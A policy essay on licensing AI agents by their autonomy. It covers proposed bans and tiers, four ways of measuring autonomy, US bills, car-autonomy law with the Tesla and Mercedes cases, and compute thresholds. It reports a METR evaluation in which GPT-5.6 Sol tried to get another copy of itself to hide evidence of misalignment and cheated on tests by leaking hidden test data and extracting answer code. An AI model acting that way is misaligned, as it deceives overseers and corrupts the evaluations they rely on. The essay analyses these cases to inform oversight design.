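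Some evidence suggests that this is already a practical problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI caught this, since a company that catches such open misbehavior would probably catch worse. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that traditional testing before release can't settle the matter, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

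METR's experience supports Cohen and colleagues' view of behavioral tests run shortly before release, but other kinds of evidence may still be useful. A regulator with access to training records and logs of internal use would know considerably more. Cohen would relax the ban if better theory showed how to build such agents safely.

Until then, the ban would depend on a system's inputs. Cohen would list the capabilities an agent needs to escape control, then estimate the resources and training methods that could produce them. Developers wouldn't be allowed to run a long-term planning algorithm with resources on that scale. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and production controls, so officials could learn about a project before it was finished. Cohen suggests computing power as a crude stand-in for capability, but his guesses at a safe limit run from "10 to the 20 something"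 operations to perhaps "10 to the 30 something", which is roughly ten billion times larger.

The ban would still allow other designs. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however capable they are, because their actions would be about as competent as a person's. He has also proposed an agent that works in a sealed room with one person and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it would have no incentive to influence the world outside. This setup would be inconvenient for many business uses, and in the abstract of his talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen concedes that solutions of this kind seem to make systems less capable. Developers are therefore unlikely to choose such designs without a rule.

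Today's chatbots are not clearly imitators or planners. In 2024, Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid", because developers had used reinforcement learning on them but their strength came from imitating human text. Legislators would have to say how much reinforcement learning turns an imitator into a planner, and companies would probably train right up to that limit. Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems and doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely will consider that too great a loss. The argument about testing shouldn't change their minds, since it concerns how little a test can reassure anyone, not how likely the danger is.

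### Would the work move abroad?

A ban in one country may just move the work to another. In the first section's example, the agent was worth 55 to its developer and the non-agent 38, so a developer that couldn't build the agent at home would leave if moving cost less than 17. The government could discourage this by also banning sales of the agent at home. If 40 of the agent's 100 in revenue came from home buyers, the agent would be worth only 15 to a developer that moved, so the developer would stay and build the non-agent. But a foreign company with enough customers elsewhere could ignore the ban, and an agent that escapes human control is dangerous wherever it was built.

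Cohen proposes signing treaties with other countries or restricting their access to the necessary resources, for example through export controls on hardware. Aguirre describes how this might happen. The US would pause the largest training runs, while indicating that it might lift the pause if other countries didn't take similar steps. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country that can manufacture advanced chips. A new body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would eventually receive reports of computer use directly from the hardware.

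Such a scheme is feasible only while few companies can make the chips. It would also count computation, from which an inspector could learn how much training took place but not whether the result was a planner or an imitator. A treaty against one architecture would need another check, such as access to the training code.

IFP, a US think tank, advises policymakers to avoid measures that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A ban by one country acting alone would be such a measure. This objection is much weaker against a license that a careful developer can get in a few months, because moving abroad may be worse for the developer than waiting.

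### Aguirre's five tiers

Aguirre would license most powerful systems rather than forbid them. He sorts systems into tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and each tier has separate requirements for training and deployment.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
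| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets specifications such as controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

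In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is general but neither strongly autonomous nor at expert level, so it falls in RT-1. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. An expert-level general model would fall in RT-2 if it were only a tool and in RT-3 if it were an agent. The agent would need approval before training and a much stronger guarantee before release. A developer could avoid both requirements by making the agent narrow, so the tiers favor specialized agents as well as non-agentic tools.

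A system has strong autonomy if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform, many-step tasks" or complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. Like the condition on passive systems in Aguirre's liability proposal, this definition covers a chatbot that customers could easily turn into an agent. But Aguirre doesn't specify how much time, money or skill the change can take and still count as easy. If a competent programmer could turn the expert-level chatbot into a working agent in an afternoon, it would probably belong in RT-3 from the start, and its developer would gain nothing by selling it as a tool. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy even though programmers could connect it to tools, presumably because it did long tasks badly. His definition therefore depends on capability as well as independence.

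### Four ways to measure autonomy

A licensing law would need a more exact test, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition even of "agent". OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. A program that completes a long job alone by following a fixed script might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

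*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures autonomy by the role left to the user, separately from the agent's capability and tools. The table below uses the example of a coding assistant that can read and edit files, run programs and put finished code into live use. Its model and tools stay the same throughout, and only its permissions change. The last column gives invented figures for how many actions the assistant takes before a person has to step in.

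| Level | User's role | What the assistant may do | Actions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggest code on request, changing nothing until the programmer accepts | 1 |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit shared files alongside the programmer, who can take over any task | 10 |
| 3 | Consultant | Lead the work in its own copy of the files, but ask the programmer about the plan and the main choices | 30 |
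| 4 | Approver | Work alone, asking only before it deletes data or puts code into live use | 200 |
| 5 | Observer | Do everything, while the programmer can only read logs and use an emergency off switch | No limit |

A company could offer all five levels in a single settings menu, so Feng and colleagues suggest an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, though a minor change might get a faster review. The certificates are still a proposal, but an existing scheme for agents that organizations build for themselves uses the same five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

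It is less clear how the outside body would determine the level. Feng and colleagues propose letting the agent attempt a set of tasks without help, then adding more help each round until it reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. But this test would give a low autonomy rating to an agent that is both reckless and incompetent. A coding assistant that deletes files without asking, and usually fails at its tasks, would need a lot of help to succeed and might rate as level 1. Feng and colleagues also count other AI systems as users, so a law would have to require the approver to be a person.

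*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes limiting the number of actions an agent takes on its own. Developers can ensure each permitted action is harmless in ordinary conditions, but nobody can be certain that a sequence of thousands is harmless. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, how many it may take in a row, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. The limit would rise gradually, with agents allowed to take T actions in a row once there was enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carried a very low risk.

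That evidence could cover only a small sample of the possible action sequences. An agent with 10 possible actions has 10 billion sequences of length 10, and ten times as many of length 11. The count also depends on what a single action is. If the coding assistant writes and runs a script that deletes a thousand files, this could count as two actions or as a thousand. Osogami would let developers define the actions and how to count them, which gives them an obvious way to stretch the limit. Agents that work together would need a joint count, and Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

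Boddy and Joseph, in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency by examining the model's internals. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly the system keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and a "probe" is a simple formula that researchers train to read one property from those numbers. Earlier researchers used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age and education.

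Boddy and Joseph hope to do the same for agency. If h is the model's list of numbers at some layer and v is the direction that corresponds to persistence, software would replace h with h + αv, adjusting α until another probe showed the desired level of persistence. Regulators could then set limits for each industry and a ceiling that no system may exceed. This method should be harder for a deceptive model to defeat than a test of its outputs, but Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it still needs to be tested experimentally. A regulator would also need access to the model's internals. And the probes would not measure what a model is permitted to do, which is an important part of the risk, since a persistent model that can only suggest code may well be safer than a docile one that can delete a live database.

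METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Its "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this differs from how long the model runs continuously. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that would take a person eight hours.

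GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on how METR scored cheating. In some tests the model exploited the test environment instead of solving the task. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
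|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. If a law required a license above 24 hours, Sol would not need one under the standard method but would under the other two, and even the standard method's confidence interval extends above 24 hours. Counting cheating as failure lowers a model's score, so a model that breaks the rules may avoid the license. A regulator worried about loss of control would want such a model to be more likely to need one. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could influence its own result.

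A score below the licensing threshold would be weak evidence that a system's autonomy is actually below it. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, notes that evaluations can help establish lower bounds on what a system can do. A licensing body would also need more independence than METR had. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR didn't change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

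The coding assistant's autonomy depends on which of the four measures is used. The user's role and the number of unsupervised actions change between level 1 and level 5. The time horizon stays the same because the model is the same, and the internal measures would probably change only a little. A regulator therefore has to choose between licensing what a product may do and licensing what its model could do. Permissions are easier to check because they are written into the software, but a customer may be able to change them. A reasonable compromise might be to license permissions and use rough measures of capability to decide which products need closer inspection.

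### What a review costs

A review can change which design a developer builds even if the regulator approves every application. Suppose an agent would earn 100, spread evenly over the two years before a better product replaces it. A six-month review uses up a quarter of that time, so the agent earns only 75. A rival design that needs no license and earns 80 is then the better choice. A three-month review leaves the agent ahead at 87.5, and the two designs earn the same if the review takes 4.8 months.

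The loss is this large only because the replacement arrives on a fixed date. If the agent could still sell for two full years after approval, the developer would lose only the cost of waiting. But AI products often earn most when they are new. If 70 of the 100 came in the first year, a review of about 3.4 months would make the rival equally attractive.

A three-month review with a 10% chance of refusal lowers the agent's expected earnings to 78.75, again below the rival's 80. A quick but unpredictable regulator can therefore discourage agents as much as a slow one. If every new tool also required a renewal and another three-month wait, developers might request every tool they could imagine needing in the first application, and the agent would start with more power than it needed.

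### Bills in Congress

US lawmakers responded to the incidents of 2026 mainly by proposing shutdown powers, audits and guidelines. The main bills wouldn't require agents to be licensed based on their autonomy.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to be able to block new requests, restrict users, reduce computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut a model down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order such measures after certain incidents, including a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

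*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Because coverage depends on cost and revenue, a chatbot and an agent of the same size would have the same duties. The agent's developer would still be more likely to receive an order, because most of the listed incidents are things an agent is more likely to do. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November 2026, the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

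The licenses in the Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, are for independent organizations that assess AI companies, not for the companies themselves. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new Commerce Department official could issue these licenses. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

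Other lawmakers had announced bills by mid-September but not formally introduced them. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, Congress would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. This bill focuses the most on agents, and a registry of agents and their builders could later support a licensing system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence". Their ban resembles Cohen's but would depend on a system's capability, so it could also cover non-agentic systems.

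### Should a license cover training and internal use?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a license that applied only to sales wouldn't have covered them. The Kill Switch Act might have missed them too. According to Broadband Breakfast, the act covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents within structured testing.

Cohen's ban and Aguirre's RT-3 would both apply before training, when there is no system yet whose autonomy could be measured. A regulator can only look at the developer's plans, such as how much computing power it will use, whether it will reward success on long tasks, and which tools the model will practice with. A training license would therefore have to rely on predictions, and it would sometimes stop a harmless system or let a dangerous one through.

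Internal use is easier to regulate because the system exists and its developer can keep logs. OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and shared the incidents it found with METR. IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require AI companies to report incidents and be transparent about how they automate their own research. Those rules would inform officials without making companies wait for approval.

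Requiring approval for each internal experiment would be very expensive, because a laboratory may run thousands. A regulator could instead approve a company's isolation and monitoring arrangements once, and require separate permission only before an agent gets access to outside systems. Inspectors would need to check that the arrangements work.

Leaving internal use unlicensed would also favor some companies over others. In the delay example, a developer that used the agent for its own work during the six-month review might recover much of the 25 it lost in sales. A large AI company with plenty of work for a coding agent could do this much more easily than a start-up that depends on selling one.

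## Do companies change the design or only the label when law turns on autonomy?

A company whose AI system is autonomous enough to need a license has three obvious ways to avoid one. It can redesign the system to do less on its own. It can keep the system as it is and describe it as something the law doesn't cover. Or it can add a human supervisor, who may or may not be able to supervise the system effectively. People who favor licensing based on autonomy hope companies will redesign their systems, or at least add supervision that works.

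The car industry probably offers the best evidence of how companies respond when a law depends on autonomy. California passed its law on self-driving cars in 2012, and its rules depend on how much a car can do without a person. But nobody has run a controlled experiment, so what each company did could have other explanations.

### Where California draws the line

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. Iowa's rules include this duty to take over in their definition of Level 3 (Iowa Legislature, 2025). A Level 4 car can also bring itself to a safe stop without help, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere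 a person could.

California requires permits for vehicles at Level 3 automation and above. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) report *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies that need a permit must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy their vehicles commercially. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must prepare a safety case. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed or operating area.

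Some of these burdens are small for a large carmaker. Twenty cars that each cover 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in 25 days, and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) put the fee for a driverless testing permit at $3,600. The safety case and the risk of later restrictions are likely to matter more. A company whose system falls below the autonomy threshold avoids all of these burdens, and the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic laws.

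A company therefore has a reason to call its system Level 2, and for years regulators relied heavily on companies' own labels. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* explains that under federal policy in 2016, manufacturers determined the level of their own systems. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, would review the choice and tell the company if it disagreed.

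California has since made relabeling harder. The rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* cover a car that can operate at Level 3 or above, or that its maker designed with that goal. The DMV may use any relevant information to decide whether a car is covered, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources. A company also can't exempt a prototype by adding a safety driver, because having a human monitor doesn't affect whether a test vehicle counts as autonomous.

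A system that actually needs constant supervision still falls outside the rules. If a chief executive promises in the media that owners will soon be able to sleep at the wheel, the DMV could treat this as evidence of what the company is designing. The company might then talk more cautiously without changing the car.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. California has treated it as Level 2 since at least 2016, when CleanTechnica (2016) reported the DMV's rating. The label seems to have been technically correct for the version involved in a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver, George McGee, later testified that he had known the car wouldn't stop at signs and traffic lights. Tesla doesn't appear to have labeled a Level 3 system as Level 2.

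Tesla gave buyers a different impression. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes a partly staged commercial in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". NHTSA found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. In 2016, the DMV drafted a regulation that would have kept words such as "autopilot" and "self-driving" out of advertising for cars below Level 3.

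It's hard to say how much the marketing contributed to the Key Largo crash. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and he said he understood that driving safely was his job. But he also said he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. He was pressing the accelerator, which had overridden Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. As he approached a T-junction, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't warn him or brake. It went through the junction at 62 miles per hour and hit the Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

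Tesla's data had shown that McGee was a poor supervisor. The car issued a "strikeout" when a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention, and McGee had received 23 in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the final trip he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. The court's order includes the plaintiffs' statement that Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

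Tesla also let drivers use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, on roads it wasn't designed for. The owner's manual said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could turn it on on a two-lane country road. After an earlier fatal crash, in 2016, federal accident investigators had recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla didn't respond, though it contends that NHTSA later rejected those recommendations.

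NHTSA eventually found a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning Autopilot did a lot of the driving but did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a voluntary recall. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the recall's changes would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash, so regulatory pressure may have produced some real redesign. But Tesla still didn't restrict the feature to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened a new investigation after counting 20 crashes that followed the recall.

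These facts are good evidence that supervision was ineffective, but poor evidence of why Tesla accepted that. A company might design a Level 2 car to avoid California's permits, or because it doesn't yet know how to build anything better at a price people will pay. Tesla's internal discussions of the permit rules would help settle this, but the litigation was about whether Autopilot was defective, not how Tesla chose Autopilot's level of automation.

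### The Benavides verdict

Tesla didn't need an autonomous-vehicle permit for Autopilot in California because the system was Level 2, but that classification didn't protect the company from product liability in Florida. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. Fortune (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom threw out the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims before trial. She let the central design claims go ahead. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she held that a reasonable jury could find a defect in a system that drivers could activate on roads it couldn't handle.

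In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to the estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total (Insurance Journal, 2026). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* interprets the verdict as agreement with two criticisms of the design, that Tesla hadn't restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and hadn't done enough to keep drivers attentive. A carmaker could fix both problems and stay at Level 2. The verdict therefore gives companies a reason to improve supervision but little reason to change the level of autonomy.

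Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, saying carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot to highways wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating. But these concessions don't explain why Tesla let a driver with 23 strikeouts keep using the system, and Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

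In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that the verdict would create a duty to add features that aren't standard in the industry. This worry is reasonable if juries in different states demand different features, but a rule that required only standard features would let the whole industry stay careless. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court doesn't throw out the judgment, three state attorneys general want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla would then owe about $170 million.

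Even if the full award survives, having a human supervisor still helps a carmaker's lawyers. Suppose a crash causes $9 million of losses and a jury divides the blame as it did in Florida. If each party pays only for its own share, the company owes about $3 million to an injured bystander. If the injured person is the driver, they would recover nothing in most states because they were mostly at fault, according to Marquette University Law School. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. The company would usually find it much harder to blame the person in the driver's seat if the car had signaled that they could look away.

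### Why Mercedes withdrew its Level 3 system

Mercedes-Benz built a car that let its driver look away from the road. Its Drive Pilot system reached the US in late 2023 as the country's first Level 3 system, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. ArenaEV reports that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, below 40 miles per hour, in daylight and clear weather, and in traffic heavy enough that there was a car ahead to follow.

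In January 2026, electrive reported that Mercedes was pausing its Level 3 system (*Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance*, 2026). In the US, Mercedes is instead equipping its updated S-Class with what WardsAuto calls "Level 2++", which isn't one of SAE's six levels. The driver has to supervise this system, so it falls outside California's definition of an autonomous vehicle.

Liability may have contributed to Mercedes's decision to reduce autonomy, since a company that tells drivers they can look away takes on more responsibility for crashes. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes this transfer explicit by assigning responsibility for a self-driving car to an authorized company. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists liability among the reasons for Mercedes's decision but gives no source for this.

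Weak demand seems a better explanation. S&P Global (2026) describes a Level 3 option for German motorways that cost €6,000 to €7,000, was of limited use and regularly switched itself off. For a buyer who values an hour of not watching the road at €10 and keeps the car for eight years, the system would have to free about 80 hours a year to be worth €6,500. That is a lot if it only works in daytime traffic jams.

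Other companies made similar decisions. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and that BMW's head of development said demand was too low to make such systems profitable. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its program in 2025. Retreats by several carmakers on both sides of the Atlantic suggest that the California permit rules weren't the main cause.

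Mercedes is also still developing autonomous cars. WardsAuto reports that it is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour and testing a driverless Level 4 taxi in Abu Dhabi. The company would bear at least as much responsibility for those cars as it did for Drive Pilot, so fear of liability seems an unlikely reason for the decision. More likely, Mercedes will accept the legal burden once customers get enough in return. In the first section's terms, Drive Pilot's V was too low to cover its K and L, and raising V might work as well as lowering L.

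Mercedes replaced a system that drove alone in a few traffic jams with one that, according to ArenaEV, works better for everyday city driving. The new system can probably do more of the driving over a year, but it needs no autonomous-vehicle permit because a person is supposed to be watching. A rule based on supervision therefore favors a broad system with a human monitor over a narrow system that works alone, even though the broad system is safer only if the monitor pays attention.

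### Telling the responses apart

A regulator who sees only a finished product and its label can't tell which response a company chose. The table lists records that would help.

| Response | What the company changes | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | What the system can do, or where it can operate | Software versions from before and after the rule, and tests with nobody supervising |
| Relabeling | The name, manual or regulatory filing | Identical software under a new description, and advertising that contradicts the filing |
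| Ineffective supervision | The person who is formally in charge | Reaction times, ignored warnings, and the share of planted errors that supervisors catch |

Dates are useful for all three. A company that restricts its product a month after a rule takes effect is more likely to be responding to the rule than one that had planned the restriction for years. Sales figures and internal forecasts would also make the Mercedes case easier to judge by showing whether Drive Pilot was failing before anyone mentioned legal costs.

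California used to make companies report every time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary interventions and gave it little information about safety. A cautious test driver could make a good car look worse than it was. The new reports cover only cases in which the driver took over because a failure had made the system unreliable. They should give more information about the system, but they won't show when a driver should have taken over but didn't.

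Regulators need to measure the supervisor's performance separately from the machine's, because improving the machine can make its supervisor less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every million miles. The company then improves the system so that it errs only once every 100,000 miles. If the driver gets bored and now catches only 80% of the mistakes, one gets through every 500,000 miles, which is twice as often as before.

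Outside cars, a company can often satisfy a supervision rule by changing what its product says rather than how it works. US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This could reward software that computes its answer from a few stated measurements, but it could also reward an opaque model that generates a plausible explanation after reaching its answer. To tell them apart, a tester could change the measurement cited in the explanation and see whether the recommendation changes. The tester could also show doctors cases in which the software is wrong, with and without the explanation. If they approve the wrong answers equally often, the exemption is rewarding better wording rather than a design that doctors can check.

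A rule requiring an operator to approve each target a weapon selects would have the same weakness if the operator had only a few seconds to decide.

### How much carries over to general-purpose models?

Cars are unusually easy to regulate. A car has one job, and its maker can list the roads and weather it can handle. A crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and a police report. A general-purpose model may both write code and negotiate with suppliers, and its mistakes can go unnoticed for months. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that even rules written for robots poorly fit highly autonomous machines that keep learning after release, because safety testing normally assumes a more stable product. They also find that the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways for robots.

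Changing an agent's level of autonomy is also much cheaper than changing a car's. A carmaker may need new sensors or computers to move up a level, and McGee's car lacked the hardware that a later self-driving version would have needed. An agent's developer may only have to change the agent's permissions. That makes real redesign easier, but the developer or a customer can reverse it just as quickly. Inspectors who checked an agent on one day would learn little about how people use it the rest of the year.

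The failure of Drive Pilot may not carry over to AI agents. Drive Pilot gave drivers a little free time under narrow conditions, while an agent that works unsupervised can save a company a large part of an employee's salary. If customers value autonomy that much, developers will be more willing to bear the cost of a license than Mercedes was to keep selling its system. They will also have more to gain from naming a supervisor who does little supervising.

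The attention problem seen with Autopilot probably carries over to agents, and may be worse. A driver watches one car and has a strong personal interest in avoiding a crash. An office worker might supervise 20 agents that each ask for approval six times an hour, which leaves 30 seconds per request and no time for other work. But software can record how long the worker looked at each request and whether they refused any. If someone approves a thousand plans in a row at two seconds each, a regulator can tell from the records that nobody is supervising the agents. Most people had no way to know how closely McGee was supervising his car before the crash.

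## Which designs do compute thresholds favor?

Compute thresholds tie legal duties to the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A company can't change that amount by calling its agent an assistant or by assigning an inattentive employee to oversee it. The amount also roughly indicates what a model can do, because language models improve fairly predictably as developers train larger ones on more data. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws.

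### Estimating training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, it performs about two operations for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, therefore give the training compute C as:

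C ≈ 6 × N × D

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware use. Another of the Commission's examples has only 1 billion parameters, but its developer trained it for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At about 490 trillion operations per second per chip, the training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, almost nine times as much as the larger model. A small model can therefore use a lot of compute if its developer trains it for long enough.

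The largest models are far above both examples in training compute. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Austria's regulator RTR estimates that Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, which anyone can download.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

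A much lower threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because a model that uses it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, so it can usually do more kinds of task. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

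The Commission originally proposed 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. It raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were research projects by non-commercial groups and didn't represent the models the Act should cover. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that, by the end of 2024, no known model had crossed the 2023 US executive order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.

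California nearly adopted a threshold in 2024 with the bill SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models with substantial further training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and in his veto message he questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation.

These rules don't count inference compute, the operations a model performs each time it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's presumption, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that none imposes any duty tied to inference. It doesn't cover US state laws.

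### Large chatbots, small agents and narrow models

The table applies the EU's rules to five designs. The compute figures are illustrative.

| Design | Training compute | Duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Model that only plays chess or predicts the weather | 10²⁴ | None |
| Chatbot using a large model | 3 × 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties for the model's developer |
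| Agent using the same large model | 3 × 10²⁵ | The same systemic-risk duties |
| Agent using a small general-purpose model, with tools and hours of running time | 10²⁴ | Lighter duties, unless the Commission decides otherwise |
| Small general-purpose model with a proof checker | 10²⁴ | Lighter duties, unless the Commission decides otherwise |

The chatbot and the agent built on the same model have the same training compute, so the threshold doesn't favor either. In the first section's terms, it adds the same amount to K for both designs and doesn't change the agent's lead. A company that sells both products needs to test the underlying model only once for these purposes. A large non-agentic model such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would be treated like an agent with the same training compute, even though it can't act. People who want the law to steer developers away from agents therefore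 can't expect much help from a compute threshold.

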